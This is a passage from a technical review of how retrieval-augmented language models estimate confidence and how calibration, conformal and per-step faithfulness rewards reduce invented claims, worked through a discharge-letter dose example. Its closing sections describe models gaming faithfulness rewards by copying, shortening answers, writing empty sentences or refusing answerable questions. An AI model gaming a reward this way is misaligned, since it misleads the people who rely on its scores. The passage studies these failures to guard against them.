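where *p* is the share of answers in a group. If ten answers about why the patient stopped aspirin split into groups of six, two and two, the entropy is 1.37 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero. For a longer answer, the system splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions.

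Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. The models received no documents in the question-answering tests. The method groups answers by meaning, and the grouping can be too strict. When one model gave a launch date as both "1998" and "1 October 1998," the method treated these as different answers. It might also separate "5 mg" from "5 mg twice daily."

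Agreement cannot reveal the repeated misreading, because all ten answers would give 2.5 mg and the entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with systematic errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats in each of 15 further samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on such errors, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.88 on other errors. It also found that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so agreement may be weaker evidence for current reasoning models than for the older models Farquhar and colleagues tested. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

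*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) varies the search queries, the retrieved documents and the model's reasoning between samples, not only the random seed. Its method used an average of 25 different documents per score, compared with 16 for other methods. This could reveal that the medicines list is old if another search found the current one, but it wouldn't help if the model misread the same page every time.

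The model can also state its confidence as a number. This requires only one answer and no access to the model's probabilities, but the numbers tend to be too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were. Stated confidence may also reflect how familiar a subject is. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models typically rated their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. For GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, the subject's fame predicted the rating better than whether the model had known the fact. Apixaban is a well-known drug, so a model might sound confident about the dose even after reading it from the wrong list.

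The last method is to train a separate predictor on examples of right and wrong answers. Its input may be the model's internal activity or just the question, documents and answer. Of the four methods, this one has the best chance of catching the repeated misreading, if the training examples include similar mistakes. On questions that invite common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for predictors that use the model's internal activity.

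Some predictors are made for RAG. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) estimates how useful each retrieved passage is for the question and treats low usefulness as a sign of a wrong answer. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention to judge whether its answer is consistent with the passages.

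Predictors need labelled examples and can fail when conditions change. Farquhar and colleagues found that one predictor was less accurate on kinds of question it had not been trained on. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) found that it was hard to make predictors trained on earlier versions of a model work on later ones. A builder who updates the model should therefore test the predictor again.

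### Confidence when passages are irrelevant or in conflict

Supplying a document can make a model appear more certain even when the document is irrelevant. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested uncertainty estimates based on word probabilities and repeated samples with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. One measure of uncertainty is zero when all ten sampled answers agree. For Mistral, on a set of general-knowledge questions, it averaged 0.48 without documents, 0.05 with an irrelevant document and 0.03 with the right one.

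When Llama 2 kept its answer after receiving an irrelevant document, its uncertainty usually rose slightly. The overall fall in uncertainty on the same general-knowledge questions must therefore have come from cases where the document changed the answer, perhaps because the model repeatedly picked up the same wrong detail.

Soudani and colleagues improved the uncertainty scores by adding a checker. Their best version multiplies the uncertainty by a number between 0.2 and 1.2, which is lowest when MiniCheck finds that the document supports the answer. With retrieved documents and Llama 2, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on three datasets from 0.64–0.73 to 0.72–0.80. The models are old, but a builder can easily try the same correction on a current one.

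Stated confidence has similar problems. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters and found an average expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.41 and 0.58 when the models used retrieved passages. They then gave two of the models the right passage, either alone or with two unhelpful ones. Average confidence rose when the added passages were irrelevant, or were related but lacked the answer. Contradictory passages damaged calibration the most, because the models chose an answer while their confidence stayed about the same.

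*Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding that, when a question requires several facts, confirming one of them can make confident wrong answers more common, and that these answers become rarer only when the evidence is complete.

Misleading passages may also make a wrong answer sound more definite. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B three passages per question and rated the tone of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). When one of the three passages was misleading, wrong answers scored about 1.2 points higher for GPT-4o and 0.9 higher for Llama than wrong answers from ordinary passages. When all three were misleading, wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher for both models. The test used only 100 questions and relied on hand-labelled tone. The prompt used to generate the false passages also specified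 a confident style without warnings, so the models may have copied that style.

To improve calibration, Liu and colleagues trained each model on about 2,000 of its own responses, in which it judged the usefulness of every passage before answering. Average expected calibration error (ECE) across the four models fell from 0.41 to 0.30, which is still poor. They also trained the models to rely on their own knowledge when passages conflict, which doesn't suit private documents because a model has no knowledge of, for example, a particular patient.

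### Rewarding honest confidence

A right-or-wrong reward gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues add one in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses what could be wrong, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

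The subtracted part is the Brier score, a measure that forecasters have long used. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*². If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the chance of being right, because the squared gap (*q* − *p*)² is subtracted from the reward and is never negative. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%.

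The formula also gives the model a reason to answer well, because with honest confidence the average reward is *p*², which grows with the chance of being right. If the reward contained only the Brier score, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and incur no penalty. Some other penalties have this problem even when the correctness reward is included. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% answer would earn an average of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the zero earned by a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence.

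Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with a form of GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two-thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. The table shows results on HotpotQA and the average over six other datasets.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
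|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate predictor | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The AUROC of 0.69 is less impressive, because when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher confidence about three times in ten. The HotpotQA test questions included both necessary paragraphs, so the table doesn't show how far confidence falls when one is missing. On the other datasets, the ECE was 0.21, which is too high for a doctor to take the stated confidence literally.

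Most of the benefit came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 and its responses were less than half as long. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

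For the discharge letter, *c* should record whether the letter supports the answer. The proof holds for any yes-or-no signal, so a developer could use a checker's verdict as *c* instead. The model would then learn to predict whether the checker will approve the answer, including when the checker is wrong. If the model and the checker both misread the old medicines list, training would reward high confidence in 2.5 mg.

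### Removing the least certain claims

Conformal methods turn confidence scores into a rule with a stated error rate. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the system splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those at or below a threshold. The aim is for every remaining claim in an answer to be correct in, say, 90% of cases.

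To set the threshold, a developer collects answers with labelled claims, called the calibration set. For each answer, the developer notes the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if it has none. The developer then sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

(number of calibration answers + 1) × (1 − target error rate), rounded up

With 99 answers and a 10% target, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new question resembles the calibration questions, the score of its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the calibration scores. The chance that it falls at or below the threshold, and that the claim is therefore deleted, is at least 90%. This works even if the scores aren't calibrated probabilities, but the system has to delete more claims when the scores are poor.

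Suppose an answer about the discharge letter makes four claims: the dose scores 0.97, "aspirin stopped" 0.95, the kidney check 0.91 and atrial fibrillation 0.62. A threshold of 0.80 removes only the atrial fibrillation claim. A threshold of 0.96 leaves only the dose, and 0.98 leaves nothing. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claim. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or nearly empty answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that search in several steps.

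The guarantee is an average over questions, so a system could meet a 10% target while making most of its errors on drug doses, as long as it did well on everything else. A builder could set a separate threshold for doses, but would need enough labelled dose answers to calibrate it. With only 50 calibration answers, a 1% target would require a 51st score, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to delete every claim.

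The assumption that new questions resemble the calibration set often fails. Chen and colleagues calibrated one system on claims written by GPT-4 and tested it on answers from Qwen3 4B. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. A hospital that changes its model, starts using longer records or adds a new department should therefore calibrate again.

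### How readers act on hedged answers

*U-Lens* (2026) cites studies in which hedges and confidence statements affected how much people trusted and relied on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) finds that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, and warns that people may therefore rely too much on wrong answers.

Even an accurate confidence estimate can mislead if readers misunderstand its wording. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people read a phrase as a higher probability when it described a common event or one with severe consequences. A doctor may therefore take "possible bleeding" as more likely than "possible rash," even if the system assigns both the same probability. A fixed scale could help, with the probability range shown beside each phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*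 (2026) used a fixed scale to elicit confidence from models, with "likely" for 60–70% and "highly likely" for 80–90%.

Readers also tend to be more confident when the system sounds more certain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low. The AI's certainty affected their confidence more than the correctness of its advice did. Adding explanations made no difference. A doctor will probably be more confident in a wrong answer if the system sounds certain of it.

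General warnings are a poor substitute for specific ones. A doctor can't tell which line to check from "AI can make mistakes", but can from "the two letters give different doses". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or cards about the risks of language models, followed by sample health conversations. The cards reduced trust, more so when they concerned health, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on the model. People who knew more about AI gained confidence, while those less inclined to analytical thinking lost some. The experiment did not test hedges inside answers.

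Specific hedges can also burden readers. *U-Lens* points out that readers of a long answer still have to decide which uncertain parts matter and what to do about them. If a summary of a patient's file contains 20 hedges, the doctor may skip the one about the dose. The system could put doubts that affect treatment first, each with a link to the relevant line, and leave the others beside the statements they concern.

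## Rewarding each step instead of the final answer

Most of the training rewards described so far give one score to a whole answer, so every word in it is rewarded or penalized together. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a right answer can follow reasoning that contains invented facts. A process reward scores each sentence or reasoning step, so training can discourage the invented parts and keep the rest.

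### Right answers with invented reasoning

Suppose the doctor asks only for the apixaban dose, and the model writes:

> The letter lists apixaban 5 mg twice daily. The last creatinine was normal, so the dose needs no reduction. The patient takes 5 mg twice daily.

Suppose a model gives the right dose but invents the patient's kidney test result (creatinine). A reward based only on the final dose makes the whole passage more likely, including the invented result. The model may then learn to invent kidney results whenever it discusses a dose, which matters because the next doctor may ask about the kidney result itself.

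In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in small reasoning models that answered questions about news articles. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers agreed with the article 67.4% of the time, but only 6.0% of its reasoning passages were free of unsupported sentences. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 92.0% and 28.4%. Some of the unsupported sentences were harmless transitions, so the researchers also checked just the sentences that mattered most to the answer. Among those, no unsupported sentences appeared in 39.1% of DeepSeek's passages and 52.9% of Qwen3's.

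They then took cases where the answer was right but the reasoning contained an invention, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the invented statement. The two models answered 59.5% and 48.8% of these questions unfaithfully. The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors out of five for each case. Still, inventions in the reasoning clearly could carry over into answers.

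Rewarding final answers can make a model's reasoning less faithful. When Nie and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and a reward for correct answers, its answers about news articles became more faithful, but its reasoning became less faithful.

### Why documents are harder to check than mathematics

Process rewards first proved useful in mathematics. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) credit Lightman and colleagues with first showing that checking each step of a solution separately improves mathematical reasoning. Researchers later automated the scoring by completing a solution many times from a given step and counting how often the final answer was right. For ordinary text, a 2023 method called Fine-Grained RLHF used human feedback to learn rewards for segments of an answer.

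In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the work by comparing a number with the known result or by running the code. No simple program can decide whether "the dose needs no reduction" follows from a letter, so a checker has to read every sentence. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short training run with 100 updates, three questions per update, 16 answers per question and five sentences per answer, which needs 24,000 checks.

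Kim and colleagues point out that scoring a step by how often it leads to a right answer still rewards a bad search that gets there by luck. They instead trained a scorer on 31,728 reasoning passages in which a larger model had judged both the logic of each step and its support in the retrieved text. They kept the steps that came after a mistake, because a model can recover from a bad search by searching again.

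The scorer then helped build training pairs for DPO, each with a better and a worse next step from the same starting point. Across five question sets, the trained model's average F1 score was 44.1, compared with 41.9 for a model trained on pairs built without the scorer. This test measured whether answers were right, so it doesn't show how many unsupported claims the method removed.

### Assigning each score to the right words

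The usual procedure has five parts:

1. Split the model's output into sentences or steps.
2. Have a checker score each one against the documents.
3. Give every token the score of its sentence.
4. Add the reward for the final answer.
5. Compare the result with other outputs for the same question and update the model.

In the version that Fan and colleagues use, the calculation is

token reward = answer reward + *w* × sentence score

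where *w* sets the weight of the sentence scores. GRPO then gives each token its own advantage, using the mean and standard deviation of the outputs' average token rewards.

Suppose the model writes four outputs about the apixaban dose. Two, like the passage above, give the right dose and contain two supported sentences and one unsupported one. The other two give the wrong dose and contain one supported sentence and two unsupported ones. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a supported sentence scores +1 and an unsupported one −1, and *w* is 1. If all sentences are equally long, the right outputs average 1.33 and the wrong ones −0.33, so the group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.83.

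The table shows the advantage of each sentence in a right output under three kinds of reward.

| Sentence | Final answer only | Sentence scores averaged | Sentence scores kept separate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "The letter lists apixaban 5 mg twice daily." | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| "The last creatinine was normal, so the dose needs no reduction." | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| "The patient takes 5 mg twice daily." | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

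Only separate scores for each sentence make the invented sentence less likely. They also let the model learn from a wrong output, because the one supported sentence in it gets an advantage of +0.6.

Averaging the step scores still helps, because an output without invented claims receives a higher reward than one with them. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that averages the step scores, combines them with the correctness reward and gives every token the same credit. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) keeps the scores separate in a system that adds passages to a memory and removes them. A bad addition can then receive a negative advantage while a useful deletion later in the same output receives a positive one.

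Fan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a system that answers from memory. Without sentence scores, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 32.6% accuracy across five question sets. Averaged sentence scores raised this to 35.5%, and separate scores raised it to 37.7%. More than half of the gain came from scoring the sentences at all, and the rest came from assigning each score to the right words.

Separate scores don't guarantee that an invented sentence gets a negative advantage. If the other three outputs had given the wrong dose and contained only unsupported sentences, the group mean would have fallen to −0.42. The invented creatinine sentence, with a token reward of 0, would then have had an advantage of +0.4. A developer can prevent this by giving every unsupported sentence the lowest possible reward, even when the final answer is right.

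### FSPO and FaithRL

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not. They traced most of the errors to wrong reasoning steps. Their method, FSPO, gives each reasoning sentence a score of +1 if it follows from the evidence, −1 if it contradicts the evidence and 0 otherwise. It adds the average of these scores to the answer reward and calculates an ordinary GRPO advantage for the output. It then reverses the sign of that advantage for contradicted sentences when the advantage is positive, and for supported sentences when it is negative.

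By this rule, the invented creatinine result scores 0, because the letter contains no result for it to contradict. The sentence keeps the positive advantage of the whole output, so training reinforces it. FSPO therefore penalises claims that contradict the document, but not invented claims about things the document leaves out. Li and Ng included the score of 0 for remarks that make no claim, such as "Wait". A developer working with patient records would need to separate such remarks from claims that the record doesn't support.

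Li and Ng trained with FSPO on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. This raised the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from 38.2% to 58.4% truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. FSPO also did better than GRPO, whether GRPO used an answer reward alone or added averaged sentence scores. These results show an improvement in factuality, but none of the hallucination tests measured whether an answer agreed with supplied documents.

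FaithRL, Nie and colleagues' method, is better suited to source-grounded answers. It gives −1 to every reasoning sentence that the passage doesn't support, even if the passage doesn't contradict it. Reasoning sentences are scored individually only if the final answer is right; otherwise, every token receives −1.

FaithRL also generates better continuations for the model to learn from. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the system cuts the output just before it and has the model continue again from there. In the example, it would keep "The letter lists apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and regenerate the rest. The old and new outputs share the same beginning, so the difference in their rewards comes from the part after the cut.

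A model could earn these rewards by writing true but useless sentences. Nie and colleagues therefore reduce the reward when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and reduce it more if the model keeps returning to the same point. A separate penalty discourages repeated phrases.

They trained three small models on 8,000 questions and tested them on five sets of questions with supplied passages. The table shows the share of faithful answers, followed by the F1 score for correctness.

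| Model | Untrained | GRPO, answer reward | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2%; 44.9 | 77.3%; 38.7 | 69.5%; 54.2 | 79.8%; 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3%; 60.2 | 80.0%; 63.7 | 81.7%; 61.5 | 83.5%; 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1%; 69.3 | 81.8%; 69.9 | 90.2%; 69.5 | 91.5%; 73.7 |

FaithRL did best in every row, but it improved faithfulness substantially only in the weakest model. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.4 percentage points, which isn't much more than the variation between training runs. Ordinary GRPO lowered the same model's faithfulness by 8.3 points while slightly improving its F1 score, so a developer who tracked only correctness would have missed the drop.

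Much of FaithRL's gain depended on the new continuations. Without them, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave faithful answers 67.2% of the time, barely more than before training, although its F1 score still rose to 54.3. Sentence scores may therefore do little to improve faithfulness unless the model also produces a better alternative to the sentence it should avoid.

The reasoning improved more clearly. Among news questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 8.3% to 5.4%. Qwen3-32B, a different model from the checker used in training, assessed the sentences, so the drops don't just reflect the trained models learning to satisfy that checker.

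On the new questions about invented statements, FaithRL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of faithful answers from 40.5% to 65.5%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 52.9%. GRPO's answer-level training thus reinforced some bad reasoning but still improved the model's results on questions designed to expose it.

Despite the extra checking, training Qwen3-1.7B with FaithRL took 29.3 GPU-hours, compared with 35.6 for ordinary GRPO, because the model generated only about an eighth as many tokens. The largest model Nie and colleagues trained and tested had 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may have different problems.

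### Following evidence through a search

A model that uses a search tool may search for something irrelevant, ignore what it finds, or give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the next piece of reasoning uses the retrieved text, and whether the final reasoning supports the answer.

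They applied these measures to Search-R1, a model with seven billion parameters whose developers rewarded only right final answers. Its searches usually followed from its reasoning, but it often neglected what it found. Xu and colleagues' method, VERITAS, therefore rewards the other two links:

reward = exact answer + 0.05 × use of evidence + 0.02 × support for the answer

The evidence score comes from a 14-billion-parameter checker trained on 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples. For the third link, a program checks whether the final answer's words appear in the reasoning just before it. VERITAS scores particular steps but adds the scores into one reward for the whole output. Xu and colleagues call this a checklist to distinguish it from rewards for every step.

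The table gives averages over seven question sets. Both VERITAS rows use only the answer and evidence rewards, which gave the most accurate model.

| Model | Exact answers | Reasoning uses the evidence | Answer appears in the reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1 with an added format reward | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| VERITAS, evidence reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | not given |
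| VERITAS, evidence reward after a delay | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |

The two versions of Search-R1 had almost the same accuracy, but the version with the format reward used its evidence far less. It often read a set of documents and then searched again without discussing them. Accuracy on questions like these is therefore a poor measure of whether the written reasoning draws on the documents.

VERITAS worked best when Xu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers for one full pass through the training data, then gradually introduced the evidence reward. They attribute the lower accuracy of the version without this delay to reward hacking. But that version was still slightly more accurate than Search-R1, and it used the evidence more than the delayed version did. If the improvement in evidence use is real, the version without the delay could be better for a doctor who checks the reasoning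 against a patient's record.

That condition is hard to check, because the checker that supplied the reward also measured the results. The improvement was also uneven. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the delayed version's accuracy rose from 38.1% to 42.3%, but better use of evidence can't explain most of that gain, because its use of evidence rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%.

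### Requiring a quotation in each step

*RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies step-level rewards to a model that detects unsupported spans of text. It builds on RL4HS, which used span F1 as the reward. Huang, Wen and colleagues found that when such a detector located none of the unsupported text correctly, its reasoning was about 20 percentage points more likely to contain no quotation from the source.

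RLSeek therefore has to quote the source in every step before it judges a claim. To check the creatinine result, it might quote "Check kidney function in two weeks" and conclude that the letter gives an instruction but no result. The reward is

reward = span F1 − quotation penalty

The penalty is 0.5 if any step lacks a quotation. Otherwise, a program finds the longest unbroken string that each quotation has in common with the source, and the penalty is the fraction of the quotation outside that string, averaged across quotations. If the detector quotes "Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" from a letter that lists 5 mg, the longest match is "5 mg twice daily," which covers 16 of the quotation's 27 characters, so the penalty is 0.41.

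Oddly, a quotation with less than half its text in the source is penalized more heavily than no quotation. This mattered little in practice, because the detector learned to copy almost perfectly. Without the penalty, only about 55% of the quoted text matched the source.

On RAGTruth, the 14-billion-parameter version of RLSeek averaged a span F1 of 60.1, compared with 58.3 for RL4HS. On question answering alone, the scores were 58.8 and 54.8. The seven-billion-parameter version averaged 57.5, but only 54.9 when Huang and colleagues removed the penalty and kept the instruction to quote. Asking for quotations in a prompt helped existing models only slightly, raising GPT-5's score from 42.2 to 43.2.

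The penalty depends on the steps, but training subtracts it from one score for the whole output, so a single missing quotation also counts against the good steps. The detector also has to use the reward for marking the right text to learn which quotations are relevant.

### Replacing the checker with word counts

Of the sentence-scoring methods here, CorVer, by Fan and colleagues, takes the least compute. It uses no checker during training. A model with 0.5 billion parameters picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and a fast index counts how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence scores −0.2 if the count is 0, −0.1 if it is 1 to 4, 0 if it is 5 to 19 and +0.1 if it is 20 or more. CorVer assigns the score to the words of that sentence and adds rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

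The counts roughly indicate whether a sentence is correct. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20.

CorVer trained two Qwen3 models in an average of 1 hour and 49 minutes on one GPU. Four rival methods took 5.5 to 10.4 times as long. CorVer's average accuracy was 35.5%, compared with 32.0% for FSPO, the most accurate rival. Three of the rivals were designed for other purposes, such as longer answers or appropriate abstention, so the accuracy comparison favours CorVer. In a separate check of one smaller model's reasoning, the share of supported facts rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%.

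Fan and colleagues tested CorVer without documents at answer time, and its reward doesn't suit the discharge letter. "Apixaban" and "atrial fibrillation" probably occur together often, so the invented reason for the prescription would get the highest score, while a patient's unusual but correctly reported dose might lose points. To check source-grounded answers with little compute, a developer could instead test whether each name and number in a sentence appears in the supplied document. This would catch "88" in an invented creatinine result, but would miss an invented claim with no number, such as "the last creatinine was normal."

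### When checking the reasoning brings little benefit

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found much less benefit in supervising the reasoning for long answers. They compared three rewards. One checked every claim in the reasoning, another checked only the final answer, and the third checked a short summary of the reasoning that the model wrote afterwards.

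Checking all the reasoning improved results on FACTS Grounding but worsened them on LongFact, which supplies no documents. It also needed much more computation. Checking the summary gave more balanced results, but on FACTS Grounding it did no better than ignoring the reasoning. With MiMo-7B, 79.4% of answers contained only supported claims when training checked the summary, and 82.3% when it ignored the reasoning.

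Wang and colleagues suspect that their judge mistook tentative thoughts for final claims. A model may write, "Is the dose 2.5 mg? No, the letter has 5 mg." This is good reasoning, but a judge that treats the question as a claim will count it as an error.

The form of the reward probably made such mistakes damaging. The main part of the score was 1 only if the judge accepted every claim, and 0 otherwise, so one misunderstood thought could cancel the credit for a long and accurate answer, and the penalty would apply to the whole output. FaithRL and CorVer instead assign a sentence's score to that sentence. The results of Wang and colleagues are good evidence against extending an all-or-nothing reward over the reasoning, but they provide little evidence about giving each step separate credit.

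The length of the answers may also matter. In FaithRL's tests the answers were short, so most of the model's claims were in its reasoning. A long answer contains many of those claims itself, so a checker can find them without reading the reasoning. The models that Wang and colleagues trained were also larger, with four and seven billion parameters, and may have made fewer reasoning errors to begin with.

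Their experiments also show a drawback of rewarding faithful long answers. The table shows results on FACTS Grounding before and after training that ignored the reasoning. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | MiMo-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers with every claim supported | 35.0% → 82.3% | 47.1% → 82.4% |
| Share of claims supported | 85.2% → 95.4% | 83.6% → 92.6% |
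| Claims per answer | 14.2 → 6.2 | 8.5 → 4.5 |
| Supported claims per answer | 12.1 → 5.9 | 7.1 → 4.2 |

The trained models made far fewer unsupported claims, but MiMo-7B also made only half as many supported ones. Shorter answers are more likely to earn the reward, because each extra claim is another chance to fail. A summary of a patient's file could get a perfect score while leaving out half the medicines.

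This happened even though the reward already included a small penalty for answers with little information. Wang and colleagues tried two replacements. When they rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's, the number of claims didn't meaningfully increase. Rewarding the number of claims directly increased it, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers. A developer who knows which facts an answer must contain, such as every medicine on a list, could reward those facts instead of length.

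### Whether the model used the step

A reasoning step can agree with the documents without affecting the answer. Suppose the model's training already makes 5 mg the likely answer, and the model writes "The letter lists 5 mg" and then answers "5 mg." Every checker described here would accept the reasoning, even if the model would have given the same answer without the letter.

A model can also give a faithful answer after unsupported reasoning. In the news test that Nie and colleagues ran before training, 67.4% of the smaller DeepSeek model's answers were faithful, but only 39.1% of its outputs had no unsupported sentence among the reasoning that mattered most. So at least 28% of the outputs combined a faithful answer with an unsupported sentence that seemed important to it. Nie and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on knowledge stored in its parameters or on a shortcut.

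None of these rewards directly tests whether a step influenced the answer. Xu and colleagues check whether the final answer appears in the preceding reasoning, but a model that had already chosen an answer could write reasoning to match. They cite other work in which researchers change reasoning steps and observe whether the answer changes.

A builder can run a similar test on the documents by changing the dose in the letter from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, which should change both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning changes but the answer remains 5 mg, the written steps don't explain the answer. If both change, the model is using the letter, but it may not be using the sentence it wrote in its reasoning. To test that sentence, the builder can leave the letter unchanged, change the dose in the reasoning and let the model continue. The model is still using the letter if it corrects the dose,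 and is relying on its own earlier words if it repeats the altered one.

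## How models exploit faithfulness rewards

Training on a faithfulness score usually raises the score, but a model can raise it without becoming more reliable, for example by making fewer claims. The models Wang and colleagues trained made about half as many claims afterwards. When Nie and colleagues removed their penalty for true but useless sentences, the share of faithful answers from their 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by about two percentage points.

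In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of reward hacking in long answers written from retrieved passages. They found that models took several shortcuts and blocking one often led to another. The table illustrates each shortcut with a reply to the doctor's question about the apixaban dose and the last kidney result.

| Shortcut | Example | Measurement that exposes it |
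|---|---|---|
| Copying | "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Aspirin stopped. Check kidney function in two weeks." | Copy share |
| Writing less | "5 mg twice daily." | Length, and supported claims per answer |
| Empty sentences | "The patient takes a dose of apixaban." | Share of sentences that a checker accepts from the question alone |
| Refusing | "The letter does not contain the answer." | Refusal rate on questions that the documents answer |

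A checker should accept the sentences in the first three replies, and many checkers would accept the fourth even though the letter gives the dose. An evaluator needs all four measurements, because a model can improve on one while getting much worse on another.

### Why copying raises the score

Pham and colleagues examined a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that a checker accepts. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that appear verbatim in the passages, and as the model's own otherwise.

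Let *k* be the share of sentences that are copied, *C* the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and *W* the share of the model's own sentences that it accepts. Then

reward = *k* × *C* + (1 − *k*) × *W*

which rearranges to

reward = *W* + *k* × (*C* − *W*)

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often, *C* − *W* is positive and every extra copied sentence raises the reward, even if *W* stays the same. (Here *k* counts sentences, whereas copy share counts words.)

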